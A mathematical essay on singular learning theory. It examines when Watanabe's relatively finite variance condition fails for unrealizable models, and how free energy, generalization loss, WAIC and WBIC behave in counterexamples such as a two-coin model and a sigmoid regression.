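Deep linear networks, which multiply matrices with no activation function in between, are convenient student models because Aoyagi has derived their learning coefficients. Experiments with them, like Watanabe's with tanh units, can check a formula for λ or a method of estimating it, but not the variance condition.

The noise requirement matters more in classification than in regression. In regression with noiseless labels, f equals K_x at each input, so E[f²] = E[K_x²] and the condition still holds. In classification, the experimenter has to draw each label at random from the teacher's class probabilities. If the label is instead always the teacher's most probable class, the true probability of that class is 1, which a network with a softmax output and bounded weights can only approach. The truth is then no longer realizable,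 and the condition needs a separate argument.

In an experiment in the 2007 paper, Watanabe fits models of six sizes, H = 1 to 6, some of which contain the truth and some of which do not. From H = 3 on, the measured generalization errors rise from 0.028 to 0.035, close to the theoretical values of 0.027 to 0.034. For H = 1 and H = 2 the paper gives no theoretical value, and the errors are 6.2 and 3.0. These errors are divergences from q, so the two small models evidently cannot reproduce the truth. WAIC is also close to the error for these two models, but its standard deviation is about 0.23, several times the size of the 1/n effects in the larger models, so the agreement is only a weak test of the theory at the 1/n scale.

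Recent theorems on learning coefficients also assume a realizable truth. In *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Kurumadani (2026) considers a teacher with H* hidden units, a student with H, bounded inputs and standard normal noise. The bound on λ comes from counting how many items, including fractions of items, fit within a fixed capacity. For a student with one input, three tanh units and one output, and a truth that is pure noise (H* = 0), the items have sizes 1, 3, 5 and so on, which are the orders of the nonzero derivatives of tanh at zero. The capacity is 3, one for each input weight, and at most three items are allowed, one for each output weight. The first item and two thirds of the second fit, so 2λ is at most 5/3. This means λ is at most 5/6, compared with 3 for a regular model with six parameters. For networks with a single input, Kurumadani's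 bounds agree with the known values.

The note on polynomial networks assumes that the data come from a network in the model. Let k be the maximum rank of the derivative of the map from weights to functions. If the derivative has rank k at all weights that produce the true function, then λ = k/2 and m = 1. The network b·a³·x³, with a and b from −1 to 1, has k = 1. If the true coefficient of x³ is nonzero and some a and b strictly between −1 and 1 produce it, then λ = 1/2. If the true coefficient is zero, the rank drops to 0 along the line a = 0, and λ = 1/6. With σ = 1, the variance constant stays below 4 in both cases. So when the model contains the truth, singularities can change λ by a factor of three while the variance condition still holds.

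These values of λ apply when the model contains the true distribution. If the same architecture is trained on data from a different distribution, K is a different function and λ can differ too.

### Regular models that miss the truth

The calculation for regular models does not use e^(−f). Let v = w − w0 be a small step away from the optimum. To first order, f is −v·∇log p(x|w0), which has mean zero because w0 is an interior minimum of the loss. The mean of f therefore begins at second order, and so does its second moment:

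E[f] ≈ ½ vᵀJv,

E[f²] ≈ vᵀIv.

J is the Hessian of L at w0, and I is the second moment under q of the gradient ∇log p(x|w0). Both matrices appear in Watanabe's *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (2009), where "nonparametrizable" means unrealizable. Since J is positive definite, the ratio of E[f²] to E[f] near w0 is at most about twice the largest eigenvalue of J⁻¹I. Any larger constant bounds the ratio close enough to w0, and the ratio is also bounded on the rest of W because W is compact.

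Differentiating log p twice shows how the two matrices are related:

J = I − E[∇²p(X|w0)/p(X|w0)].

If q = p(x|w0), the last term is the integral of ∇²p over all x. This integral is zero because p integrates to 1 for every w. So I = J, and the ratio is 2 in every direction, which agrees with the argument from realizability. Watanabe notes in the 2012 paper that in this case J is the Fisher information matrix. If the truth is unrealizable, the last term may not be zero, and J can be much smaller than I.

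Suppose the model is normal with unknown mean a and variance 1, while the data have mean 0 and variance s². The model has the wrong variance, but a = 0 is still the optimum. Here J = 1 and I = s², and

E[f²] = s²a² + a⁴/4 = 2s²K + K².

For s = 3 the ratio near the optimum is 18 instead of 2.

A large ratio means that the posterior is too narrow. In the 2009 paper, Watanabe finds that the best-fitting parameter varies from sample to sample with covariance J⁻¹IJ⁻¹/n, while the posterior has covariance J⁻¹/n. In the example, the sample mean has a standard deviation of 3/√n, three times that of the posterior.

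The learning coefficient λ is d/2 regardless of I. The singular fluctuation ν is half the trace of IJ⁻¹, so 2ν is the sum of the eigenvalues of IJ⁻¹, the largest of which determines C. In the example, λ = 0.5 and ν = 4.5. The expected generalization loss is 0.5/n above L(w0), just as it would be with the correct variance, but the expected training loss is 8.5/n below L(w0) instead of 0.5/n. WAIC corrects for this difference. In the regular case, its correction agrees asymptotically with that of the Takeuchi information criterion, an older criterion for models that do not contain the truth, which uses the trace of IJ⁻¹ as its penalty.

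The definition of regularity requires a single optimal parameter, which a mixture of two normal distributions never has, because swapping its components gives the same distribution. Watanabe points out that these duplicate optima make no difference if the model does not contain the true distribution and the loss is bowl-shaped around each optimum, because the posterior has the same form near all of them.

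He also associates regularity with models too simple for their data, and singularity with models that have more structure than the truth requires. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for small models, but it leaves out the case that is both singular and unrealizable, where neither of the two calculations applies.

*Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* treats the two matrices as equal in its proof of the condition. It uses the Fisher information as both the Hessian of the loss and the second moment of the gradient, and concludes that E[f²] = 2K + o(K). The condition does hold for causal graphs that can reproduce the true distribution, and the argument from realizability proves it where the optimum is singular and a second-order expansion is not enough. But the proposition also covers graphs that cannot reproduce the true distribution, and for them I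 and J generally differ. The ranking of graphs should still hold, because the penalty for a poor fit grows in proportion to n and outweighs any uncertainty about the logarithmic term.

### A test for singular models

The matrices I and J also give a quick way to detect when the condition fails. Suppose w0 is an optimal parameter in the interior of W, and v is a direction with vᵀJv = 0. At w0 + tv, the second moment of f is t²·vᵀIv plus smaller terms. The excess loss K has no t² term, and it has no t³ term because that would make K negative on one side of w0. So K is at most of order t⁴. If vᵀIv is positive, the ratio of E[f²] to K grows at least as fast as 1/t² as t approaches 0, so no constant C can bound it.

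Relatively finite variance therefore requires I to vanish in every direction v in which J vanishes. I vanishing along v means that v·∇log p(x|w0) is zero for almost every x. To first order, a step along v must therefore leave the density at almost every x unchanged, not just the average log density.

In the regression model y = abx + noise, the gradient of log p at the optimal parameter (0, b) is (bxy, 0), so I and J both have b² in the upper left corner and zeros elsewhere. Both matrices vanish in the direction of the second parameter, which is the direction of the optimal set. At the origin, both are zero matrices. The model passes the test at every optimal parameter because the truth is realizable, which guarantees that I = J.

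The test applies only to interior optima because the loss can have a nonzero slope at an optimal parameter on the boundary of W. If the loss rises linearly inward along v, K is of order t and E[f²] is of order t², so the ratio E[f²]/K stays bounded even if J vanishes along v and I does not.

Passing the test does not establish the condition. If the optimal set is a curve or a surface, the ratio of vᵀIv to vᵀJv also has to stay bounded as w0 moves along it. Higher-order terms also matter, and a change of parameter can leave a failure visible only in them. Watanabe's Gaussian example with a single optimal parameter a = 0 fails the test, since J is zero there and I is not. If we write a = b³, the family of distributions is the same and the inequality still fails, but both matrices are zero at b = 0, so the example passes the test.

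## Failure with a single best distribution

Watanabe's Gaussian counterexample has only one parameter, so one can work out by hand what replaces the standard formulas when relatively finite variance fails. The truth is the standard normal distribution in the plane, with its centre at the origin. The model consists of normal distributions with the same unit variances and with centre (a, b(a)), where

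b(a) = √(a⁴ − a² + 1).

The centres form a curve that does not pass through the origin, so the truth is unrealizable. Different values of a give different distributions, so the parameter is identifiable. The pair is singular only because the loss is too flat at its minimum.

### One optimum, but too much noise

The divergence between two unit normals is half the squared distance between their centres. The squared distance from the origin to the model's centre is a² + (a⁴ − a² + 1) = 1 + a⁴, so the divergence from the truth is (1 + a⁴)/2. It has its minimum of 1/2 at a = 0 and nowhere else. The best distribution has its centre at (0, 1), and the excess loss is

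K(a) = a⁴/2.

At a data point (x, y), the log density ratio is

f = −ax − h(a)y + a⁴/2, with h(a) = b(a) − 1 ≈ −a²/2.

Since x and y are independent with mean 0 and variance 1,

E[f²] = a² + h(a)² + a⁸/4 ≈ a².

The ratio E[f²]/E[f] is therefore about 2/a² near the optimum. It is 200 at a = 0.1 and 20,000 at a = 0.01, so no constant C bounds it. The older, renormalizable form of the condition also fails, because the divergence from the best distribution to the model is about a²/2, while the loss rises by only a⁴/2.

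*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) splits relatively finite variance into two requirements, essential uniqueness and the bound on the second moment. Watanabe's example satisfies essential uniqueness but violates the bound.

The proof fails at the division step. With a = 2^(1/4)·u, the excess loss is u⁴, so f would have to be divisible by u². But the lowest-order term of f is linear in u, so dividing by u² leaves a term proportional to x/u, which is unbounded near the optimum.

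### Where the posterior goes

Let Z be the sum of the n observed x-values divided by √n, and let Z′ be the same for the y-values. Both are standard normal. The total excess loss on the sample is

nK_n(a) = n·a⁴/2 − √n·a·Z − √n·h(a)·Z′.

Near the optimum the last term is smaller than the second by a factor of order a, so we can ignore it for now. Setting the derivative of the rest to zero gives 2n·a³ = √n·Z, and the minimum is at

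a* = (Z/(2√n))^(1/3),

which is of order n^(−1/6). The second derivative there is 6n·a*², so for large n the posterior is approximately normal, with centre a* and standard deviation 1/√(6n·a*²). This width is of order n^(−1/3). The prior has no influence on either quantity at this order, as long as it is smooth and positive near zero.

If the standard theory applied, the posterior would concentrate where K is about 1/n, and both its typical distance from the optimum and its width would be of order n^(−1/4). Here the distance is larger and the width is smaller. For a million data points and Z = 1, the posterior's centre is at 0.079 and its standard deviation is 0.005. The best parameter, a = 0, is 15 posterior standard deviations from the centre, and this number grows like n^(1/6). A statistician who used the posterior to infer the best parameter would be nearly certain that it is not 0, which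 is the correct value.

The posterior still converges to the best distribution, because a* goes to zero, but it converges more slowly. In the same numerical case, the excess loss at the centre is 2·10⁻⁵, twenty times 1/n.

The order of this excess loss follows from how fast the variance shrinks. Van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, discuss a family of assumptions known as Bernstein conditions, which in the present notation read

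E[f²] ≤ B·K^κ, with κ between 0 and 1.

Relatively finite variance is the case κ = 1. In the counterexample, E[f²] is about √(2K), so κ = 1/2. Comparing mean and noise as before shows that a sample of size n can separate a parameter from the best one once K is above order n^(−1/(2−κ)). This order is 1/n for κ = 1 and n^(−1/2) for κ = 0, which are the fast and slow rates of classical learning theory. The counterexample's rate, n^(−2/3), lies between them.

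### The free energy

At the minimum, √n·a*·Z equals 2n·a*⁴, so

nK_n(a*) = n·a*⁴/2 − 2n·a*⁴ = −(3/2)·n·a*⁴ = −0.595·|Z|^(4/3)·n^(1/3).

The free energy contains this term because the marginal likelihood is an integral of exp(−nK_n) that values of a near a* dominate. The average of |Z|^(4/3) for a standard normal Z is 2^(2/3)·Γ(7/6)/√π, or 0.831. The finite width of the posterior contributes half the logarithm of 6n·a*², which grows like (1/3) log n. The result is

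E[F_n] ≈ nL(w0) − 0.495·n^(1/3) + (1/3) log n + constant.

The Z′ term, ignored so far, changes F_n by an amount of order n^(1/6) on a given sample. The sign of this change is random, and its average over samples is bounded.

Resolution of singularities gives λ = 1/4 and m = 1 for this K, so the standard formula would be nL(w0) + (1/4) log n plus a constant. This formula omits the leading correction and has the wrong coefficient of log n. With a uniform prior between −1 and 1 and n = 1,000, the expected free energy is about 2.5 below nL(w0), while the integral without noise gives a value 1.7 above it. At n = 1,000,000, the expected free energy is 45 below nL(w0), and the integral without noise gives 3.4 above.

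The standard formula does remain valid as an upper bound on the average. The free energy is minus the logarithm of an integral of exponentials, which is a concave function of the exponent. By Jensen's inequality, replacing the random exponent −nK_n with its mean −nK can therefore only raise the expected result:

E[F_n] ≤ nL(w0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1).

This argument uses no bound on the variance, so the upper bound that Troiani and Murfet prove for the Solomonoff distribution, when averaged over samples, does not need relatively finite variance either. Without the condition, the matching lower bound is lost.

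### A loss below that of the best parameter

The expected generalization loss is the increase in expected free energy from n to n + 1 data points. The increase of −0.495·n^(1/3) is −0.165·n^(−2/3), and the logarithm contributes only 1/(3n). Hence

E[G_n] ≈ L(w0) − 0.165·n^(−2/3).

The standard proof's expansion of the predictive loss gives the same answer. The first term is the posterior mean of f, which is about a*⁴/2 and averages 0.165·n^(−2/3). The second term is minus half the posterior variance of f. Since f is about −ax, this variance is x²/(6n·a*²), which averages 0.659·n^(−2/3). The two terms therefore average (0.165 − 0.330)·n^(−2/3) = −0.165·n^(−2/3) in total.

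So the predictive distribution is on average better than the best distribution in the model, and its loss approaches L(w0) from below. This is impossible if the truth is realizable, because L(w0) is then the entropy of q, and no prediction can have a lower expected loss. If the truth is unrealizable but regular, this is possible in principle, but for large n the standard formula gives an expected loss of L(w0) + d/(2n), which is above L(w0).

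In the counterexample, the gain comes from averaging. The predictive distribution is a mixture of unit normals, which is not in the model. The centres near (0, 1) almost follow the unit circle around the truth, so the average of several centres lies inside the circle. If the posterior variance of a is τ², the mean of the mixture is closer to the origin by about τ²/2, which lowers the loss by the same amount. The mixture is also slightly wider than a unit normal in the x direction, but the positive and negative effects of the extra width on the loss cancel at this order.

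If one instead draws a single parameter from the posterior and predicts with it, the expected loss is 0.165·n^(−2/3) above L(w0). No single parameter can do better than w0. The balance between the two effects depends on the temperature. When the likelihood has an exponent β, the centre of the posterior stays at a*, but its variance is proportional to 1/β. The expected loss of the predictive distribution then differs from L(w0) by

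0.330·(1/2 − 1/β)·n^(−2/3).

The difference is negative at β = 1, the ordinary Bayesian case, and zero at β = 2. As β goes to infinity, the posterior shrinks to the maximum likelihood estimate and the difference rises to +0.165·n^(−2/3).

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, call it hypercompression when the posterior average is much closer to the truth than the distributions it averages over. They find it in linear regression. In their simplest experiment, about half the data points lie exactly at (0, 0), while the model assumes the same noise level everywhere. In an earlier, longer version, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) report that the predictive distribution has a lower cumulative log loss than the best single distribution until about n = 100. Over the same period, its cumulative squared error is about three times that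 of the best distribution. The predictive distribution can therefore have a good log loss even when the posterior consists of poor distributions.

Watanabe's example is milder, because the gain per data point and the excess loss of individual parameters both shrink at the rate n^(−2/3), but the cumulative gain keeps growing. If the data came from the best distribution, then by Markov's inequality the marginal likelihood would exceed the likelihood of w0 by a factor of e^k with probability at most e^(−k). Grünwald and van Ommen use a version of this bound that averages over the prior. In the counterexample, k is about 45 on average at a million data points. This would be overwhelming evidence against the model, but a statistician could not compute k directly without knowing w0.

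### The constant in the 2010 paper

Watanabe gives the losses as multiples of a constant Q, for which the paper prints 2^(7/6)·Γ(7/6)/√(2π), or 0.831. The multiples are right, but this value is too large by a factor of 2^(4/3), or about 2.5. In the derivation, Q is the average of n^(2/3)·a*⁴. Since a* is the cube root of Z/(2√n), its fourth power contains the factor 2^(−4/3), which the printed formula omits. The correct value is

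Q = 2^(−2/3)·Γ(7/6)/√π = 0.330.

The effect on the losses at temperature 1 is as follows. All entries are coefficients of n^(−2/3), and the losses are relative to L(w0).

| Expected quantity | Multiple of Q | With the printed Q | With the correct Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the predictive distribution on new data | −1/2 | −0.415 | −0.165 |
| Loss of the predictive distribution on training data | −5/2 | −2.077 | −0.824 |
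| Loss of a single posterior draw on new data | +1/2 | +0.415 | +0.165 |
| Loss of a single posterior draw on training data | −3/2 | −1.246 | −0.495 |
| Posterior variance of log p at a data point | 2 | 1.662 | 0.659 |

Checking the identity between generalization loss and free energy does not expose this error, because the free energy term is −(3/2)·Q·n^(1/3) and both sides scale with Q. The check does expose a second error. The paper approximates nK_n by a parabola and gives its depth as 3n·a*⁴, twice the true value. That depth would be right if the parabola passed through zero at a = 0, but the parabola is accurate only near a*. With the doubled depth, the free energy would imply a generalization loss of L(w0) − Q·n^(−2/3) instead of L(w0) − (Q/2)·n^(−2/3). The second error does not affect the losses in the paper, which depend only on the position and width of the posterior. The exponents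 1/3 and −2/3 are correct despite both errors.

### What happens to WAIC and WBIC

The correction that WAIC makes to the training loss still works here. It rests on what Watanabe calls the equations of states. At temperature 1, the main one is

expected generalization loss = expected training loss + expected posterior variance of log p(X_i|w),

up to a remainder smaller than n^(−γ), where γ is called the index. In the table, −0.824 + 0.659 = −0.165, as required.

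The relation still holds because it can be derived without dividing f by the square root of K. Suppose one more data point X is added to the likelihood with weight α, and let F(α) be the expected free energy, measured relative to w0. At α = 0 the posterior does not use X, so the increase from F(0) to F(1) is the loss on a new data point. At α = 1 the posterior has already used X once, so the increase from F(1) to F(2) is the loss on a training point. The first increase minus the second is about −F″, which is the posterior variance of log p(X|w). This approximation requires the third derivative of F to be negligible at order n^(−γ), along with two weaker conditions on how F′ and F″ change with n.

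Under relatively finite variance, the index is 1. In the counterexample, the losses differ from L(w0) by terms of order n^(−2/3), while the third derivative of F is at most of order 1/n, so the equations hold with index 2/3. This result concerns averages over samples, and Watanabe leaves the random behaviour of the individual quantities to future work. Leave-one-out cross-validation does not need the equations, because its expected value is the expected generalization loss for n − 1 data points (Watanabe, 2024, *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*).

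The size of the correction does change. In the counterexample, the summed posterior variance V_n, which Watanabe calls the functional variance, grows on average like 0.659·n^(1/3). The singular fluctuation ν is half the limit of this average, so it is infinite. V_n averages about 7 at a thousand data points and about 66 at a million. For a regular one-parameter model that contains the true distribution, it would be about 1 at any large sample size. A large V_n alone does not show that the condition fails, because a regular model with badly misspecified noise can also produce one, but in that case V_n stops growing as n increases.

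WBIC overestimates the free energy by about (1/6) log n, an error of the same order as the complexity penalty it is meant to estimate. Its posterior has temperature exponent β = 1/log n, and the centre a* does not depend on β, so WBIC does contain the new n^(1/3) term. But the posterior average of nK_n exceeds its minimum by 1/(2β), or (1/2) log n, once n^(1/3) is much larger than log n. The free energy exceeds the same minimum by only (1/3) log n.

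Watanabe suspects that a more general law covers both cases but says the general nonrenormalizable case is still difficult. Ten years later, Nagayasu and Watanabe compared the n^(1/3) term with the larger √n term that appears when several different distributions are equally good (*Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, 2020).

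## Failure when several distributions are equally good

Suppose a coin is fair, but the model contains only two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.3 and one with probability 0.7. By symmetry, both have the same average loss, L = −½ log 0.21, or 0.780 per toss. The model therefore has two different optimal distributions, and its free energy contains a term of order √n.

### The evidence as a random walk

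Let S_n be the number of heads minus the number of tails after n tosses. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3, so the logarithm of the odds is 0.847·S_n if the two coins start out equally probable. Since the real coin is fair, this is a random walk without drift. After 10,000 tosses |S_n| averages about 80. With 5,040 heads and 4,960 tails, for example, the odds are more than 10^29 to one for the 0.7 coin, although the two coins are equally good. The walk is certain to return to zero eventually, so the favoured coin keeps changing, at longer and longer intervals.

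The free energy is

F_n = nL − log cosh(0.424·S_n) ≈ nL − 0.424·|S_n| + log 2,

where the approximation holds once |S_n| is more than a few tosses. The average of |S_n| is about 0.798·√n, which gives

E[F_n] ≈ nL − 0.338·√n + log 2.

At n = 10,000, the middle term is −33.8, while the usual penalty for a regular model with one parameter, (1/2) log n, is 4.6.

### Two distributions or two parameters

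Relatively finite variance implies that all optimal parameters give the same distribution, so it fails here, where two different coins are equally good. The log density ratio f between the two coins is always 0.847 or −0.847, and its mean is zero. Therefore E[f²] = 0.718 and E[f] = 0, and no constant C satisfies E[f²] ≤ C·E[f].

Two optimal parameters cause no such failure if they give the same distribution. Let the probability of heads be w², with w between −1 and 1, and let the true probability be 0.25. The optimal parameters are 1/2 and −1/2. Both give the same distribution, so the difference between their log likelihoods is zero on every sample instead of following a random walk. The free energy has its usual term of (1/2) log n.

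The two-coin model has to be disconnected, because any continuous path from 0.3 to 0.7 would include the fair coin and make the true distribution realizable. With more than two outcomes, a connected family of distributions can go around the true distribution and have equally good members on either side of it.

In the 2022 review, Watanabe assumes that all optimal parameters give the same distribution and refers readers elsewhere for the case where they give different distributions. Nagayasu and Watanabe gave the general result for that case.

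### The theorem of Nagayasu and Watanabe

For a model with several optimal distributions, the theorem gives

E[F_n] = nL(w0) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1),

E[G_n] = L(w0) − μ/(2√n) + o(1/√n).

Its assumptions are clearest in Nagayasu's later restatement in *Generalization Analysis on dependency of Model Complexity in Bayesian Deep Neural Network* (2024). The optimal set must split into separate pieces, each with a single distribution that differs from those on the other pieces. The statement allows infinitely many pieces, but the proof covers only finitely many. The variance condition is relaxed so that, for every w, the inequality must hold for at least one optimal w0 instead of all of them. Near one of the pieces, this amounts to the ordinary condition with w0 taken from that piece. The formula for the generalization loss also assumes that E[G_n] has an asymptotic expansion.

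The proof divides the parameter set into regions, one around each piece. Within region i the standard theory applies, with its own learning coefficient λ_i and multiplicity m_i. The marginal likelihood is the sum of the contributions from the regions, and the largest one dominates, so up to a bounded term

F_n = the smallest value over i of [ nL_n(w_i) + λ_i log n − (m_i − 1) log log n ],

where w_i is an optimal parameter in region i. The optimal parameters have the same average loss, but their losses on a given sample differ. By the central limit theorem, nL_n(w_i) is approximately nL(w0) − √n·Z_i, where the Z_i are jointly normal with mean zero and the same covariances as the log densities log p(X|w_i). The winner is the region with the largest Z_i, and μ is the expected value of this maximum.

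So the standard formula holds on each sample if w0 is the optimal parameter that fits that sample best. If one fixes w0 in advance, the formula is off by an amount of order √n whenever another optimal parameter fits better. In the coin example, if w0 is the 0.7 coin and the 0.3 coin fits better, F_n is about 0.847·|S_n| below nL_n(w0).

For two optimal distributions, the maximum is (Z₁ + Z₂)/2 + |Z₁ − Z₂|/2, and its expected value is

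μ = √(V/2π),

where V is the variance of the log density ratio between the two. For the coins V = 0.718, which gives μ = 0.338 again.

The number λ̂ is the average of the λ_i, weighted by the probability that each region dominates. If two different optimal distributions have learning coefficients 1/2 and 3/2, each region dominates for half of all large samples, and λ̂ = 1. If both regions contained the same distribution, the region with λ = 1/2 would always dominate, because its prior volume shrinks more slowly and there would be no random difference in fit to outweigh that advantage. The number m̂ is the average of the m_i with the same weights, so it need not be an integer.

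With three or more optimal distributions, the weights depend on the covariances of their log densities. If three log densities have equal variances and are uncorrelated, each distribution has the highest likelihood a third of the time. But if the first two distributions are almost the same, one of those two has the highest likelihood about half the time, and the third has it the other half.

### An experiment with one sigmoid unit

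Nagayasu and Watanabe test the free energy formula on a regression problem. The input x is uniform between −2 and 2, and the true regression curve is a symmetric trapezoid, which rises from 0 to 1, stays at 1 between x = −1 and x = 1, and falls back to 0. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The model is a single sigmoid unit,

y = σ(ax + b) + noise, with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A sigmoid can follow the rising side of the trapezoid or the falling side, but not both. The optimal parameters are (5.13, 7.71) and (−5.13, 7.71), which give mirror-image curves. The model has two parameters and is regular at each optimum, so λ̂ = 1 and m̂ = 1, and the formula predicts nL(w0) − μ√n + log n plus a bounded term.

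They computed the average free energy for sample sizes n from 100 to 600, using 10,000 simulated samples at n = 100 and up to 60,000 at n = 600. The measured values follow the predicted curve with a roughly constant gap, as expected if the remainder is bounded.

Numerical integration gives V ≈ 19.7 and μ ≈ 1.8 for this problem. Between n = 100 and n = 600, μ√n therefore grows by about 26 while log n grows by only 1.8, so the experiment tests the √n term well but λ̂ much less well.

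The uniform prior from 0 to 20 for a, given in both the preprint and Nagayasu's thesis, cannot be right as printed. It excludes the optimum at a = −5.13, which would leave only one optimal distribution. The √n term would then vanish and, apart from the bounded term, the average free energy at n = 600 would lie above nL(w0) instead of about 37 below it. The measurements agree with the two-optimum formula, so the simulations presumably used a range that included both negative and positive values.

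The thesis adds an experiment on the generalization loss. The data come from four round Gaussians centred at the corners of a square, and the model is a mixture of two. Rotating the square by 90 degrees leaves the true distribution unchanged but generally turns the best mixture into a different, equally good one. The average generalization loss rose from 2.569 at n = 100 to 2.586 at n = 500, as the theorem predicts. This is weak evidence, because each average comes from only 100 simulations and has a standard error of about 0.011, so the difference of 0.018 is only slightly larger than its standard error of 0.016.

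### Where the lower loss comes from

According to the theorem, the expected generalization loss is below L(w0) and rises towards it as the sample grows. Nagayasu explains that the posterior concentrates on whichever optimal distribution is closest to the sample, which lowers the generalization loss.

The two coins are a counterexample to this explanation. Both have an expected loss of L on the next toss, so a statistician who always predicts with the coin that fits the sample best also has an expected loss of exactly L. Selecting the coin this way lowers the training loss and the free energy, but it cannot lower the generalization loss.

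The gain comes instead from samples for which the posterior gives substantial weight to both coins. In these samples S_n is close to zero, so the predictive probability of heads, 0.5 + 0.2·tanh(0.424·S_n), is close to the true value of 0.5.

| Lead \|S_n\| | Posterior probability of the leading coin | Predictive probability of the leading side | Expected loss below L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0872 |
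| 2 | 0.845 | 0.638 | 0.0476 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 0.687 | 0.0119 |
| 6 | 0.994 | 0.698 | 0.0023 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.700 | 0.0004 |

The mixture of the two coins always has a lower expected loss than either one alone, but the difference is negligible once the lead exceeds six or so. For even n, S_n takes each of the small even values with probability of about 0.798/√n. Adding up the gains, with every lead except 0 counted twice, gives 0.212, and multiplying by this probability gives

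E[G_n] ≈ L − 0.169/√n.

This agrees with μ/(2√n), and the calculation does not assume that an expansion exists. At n = 10,000 the average gain is 0.0017 per toss. More than 99 percent of that gain comes from the 5.6 percent of samples with a lead of at most six.

Raising the likelihood to a power β also tests whether selection causes the gain. As β grows, the posterior concentrates on the leading coin even when the lead is small, and the gain shrinks. In the limit of large β, only exact ties contribute, so the average gain is 0.070/√n for even n and zero for odd n. If selection were the cause, the gain should be largest in this limit.

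The free energy is the sum of the losses from predicting the tosses one after another. A random walk comes close to zero on the order of √n times in n steps, and each visit adds a bounded gain. This is why gains that occur only at near-ties add up to 0.338·√n.

More data make the predictions worse in this example. Before the first toss, the statistician gives both coins equal weight and therefore predicts heads with probability 0.5, which is the true probability. The expected loss is then 0.693. It increases to 0.706 after one toss and rises toward a limit of 0.780 as the tosses continue. Nagayasu compares the rising loss with deep double descent, in which the test error of a neural network can increase with sample size, but leaves open whether the two are related.

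### What happens to WAIC and WBIC

Nagayasu leaves the behaviour of the two criteria in this setting to future work. For the coins we can compute both.

WAIC is correct on average to order 1/√n. The expected training loss of the predictive distribution is L − 0.507/√n and the average correction is 0.338/√n, which add up to L − 0.169/√n. But WAIC can be far off on individual samples. When the posterior has clearly settled on one coin, the correction is almost zero, and WAIC is below the generalization loss by 0.424·|S_n|/n. At an exact tie, the correction is 0.18 per toss, so WAIC is 0.87, while the generalization loss is 0.69. These errors cancel on average. Leave-one-out cross-validation has the same problem at a tie. Removing one head shifts the posterior towards the 0.3 coin, which lowers the predictive probability of heads to 0.42, so the loss on the removed toss is −log 0.42, or 0.87.

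WBIC is more accurate here than in Watanabe's example with a single best distribution, where its error was a multiple of log n. Its posterior raises the likelihood to the power β = 1/log n, which weakens the evidence for the distribution that fits the sample best, but that distribution's lead is typically of order √n, large enough to outweigh the weakening. At n = 10,000, the average WBIC is within 0.1 of the average free energy.

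### A continuum of equally good distributions

The proof of the theorem does not cover optimal distributions that form a continuous curve. To see what can change, let the truth be the standard normal distribution in the plane, and let the model consist of unit normals with centres anywhere on the unit circle. All of them are equally far from the truth, so every parameter is optimal. With a uniform prior on the angle, the marginal likelihood is a Bessel function of the distance between the sample mean and the origin, and

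E[F_n] ≈ nL − 1.253·√n + (1/4) log n + constant.

The √n term is still the expected maximum of a Gaussian process, now over the whole circle. The logarithmic term, however, can no longer be computed from the prior volume. The excess loss is zero everywhere, so this volume does not shrink as ε goes to zero, and a learning coefficient computed from it would be 0 instead of 1/4. The posterior nevertheless contracts to an arc of width order n^(−1/4) around the direction of the sample mean.

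Every distribution on the circle has close neighbours that fit the sample almost equally well, so the posterior always averages over several of them. As in Watanabe's example, this average has its mean inside the circle, closer to the truth. This lowers the generalization loss by 0.627/√n on average, and it does so on practically every sample, not just on the few samples with near-ties.

Nagayasu predicts that corrections to the free energy are at most of order √n. A short argument supports this under Watanabe's analyticity and moment assumptions. The free energy is at least the minimum of nL_n(w) over the parameter set. The noise in nL_n(w) is √n times a process whose maximum has bounded expectation, so E[F_n] is at least nL(w0) minus a constant times √n. The order √n corresponds to the Bernstein condition with κ = 0, under which the variance of the log density ratio need not shrink as the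 excess loss goes to zero.

### Choosing between equally wrong models

Statisticians knew long before singular learning theory that a posterior may not converge when the model is wrong. Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) showed that the posterior is eventually confined to a set that can contain more than one point, and gave an example in which it does not converge to any distribution on that set. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the confinement result to much larger models, proving that the posterior concentrates near the points that minimize the divergence from the true distribution. This result does not determine how the posterior divides its weight among those points.

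Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, study this division for pairs of models with equal prior probability. Their simplest case is a fair coin with candidate biases of 0.4 and 0.6. Both candidates have a posterior probability above 1 percent in 27 percent of datasets with 1,000 tosses, but in only 0.9 percent of datasets with a million tosses. In the limit, each candidate receives a posterior probability of 1 in half of all datasets, behaviour they call "ugly".

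The behaviour that Yang and Zhu call "bad" occurs when the two models share the same best distribution. For example, suppose the data are standard normal, and one model restricts the mean to negative values and the other to positive values. If both models assume the correct variance of 1, the posterior probability of the negative model varies from dataset to dataset, and its distribution becomes uniform between 0 and 1 in the limit of large samples. One of the two signs then gets more than 99 percent probability in 2 percent of large datasets, but this rises to 44 percent if both models assume a variance of 1/9. The models' predictions still converge, since both estimates of the mean go to zero. Merging the models gives a single regular model, so relatively finite variance holds whether or not the assumed variance is right. Yang and Zhu find that the limiting behaviour depends on whether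 the best distributions differ, not on whether the models are right, so their "ugly" cases are the ones that violate essential uniqueness.

Researchers used simulations to try to explain why Bayesian methods so often report near-certainty about evolutionary trees. In one simulation, four species split from a common ancestor at the same time, so none of the three possible branching trees is better than the others. The simulated DNA evolves at different rates at different sites, but the analysis assumes a single rate. Because of this error, the best fit of each tree has an internal branch of length 0.010 instead of 0, and the three best fits are different distributions. With the longest sequences, one of the trees had a posterior probability above 99 percent in 97 percent of the datasets. In related simulations with three species, the internal branch shrinks to zero, so all three trees give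 the same distribution, and the posterior probabilities remain spread out.

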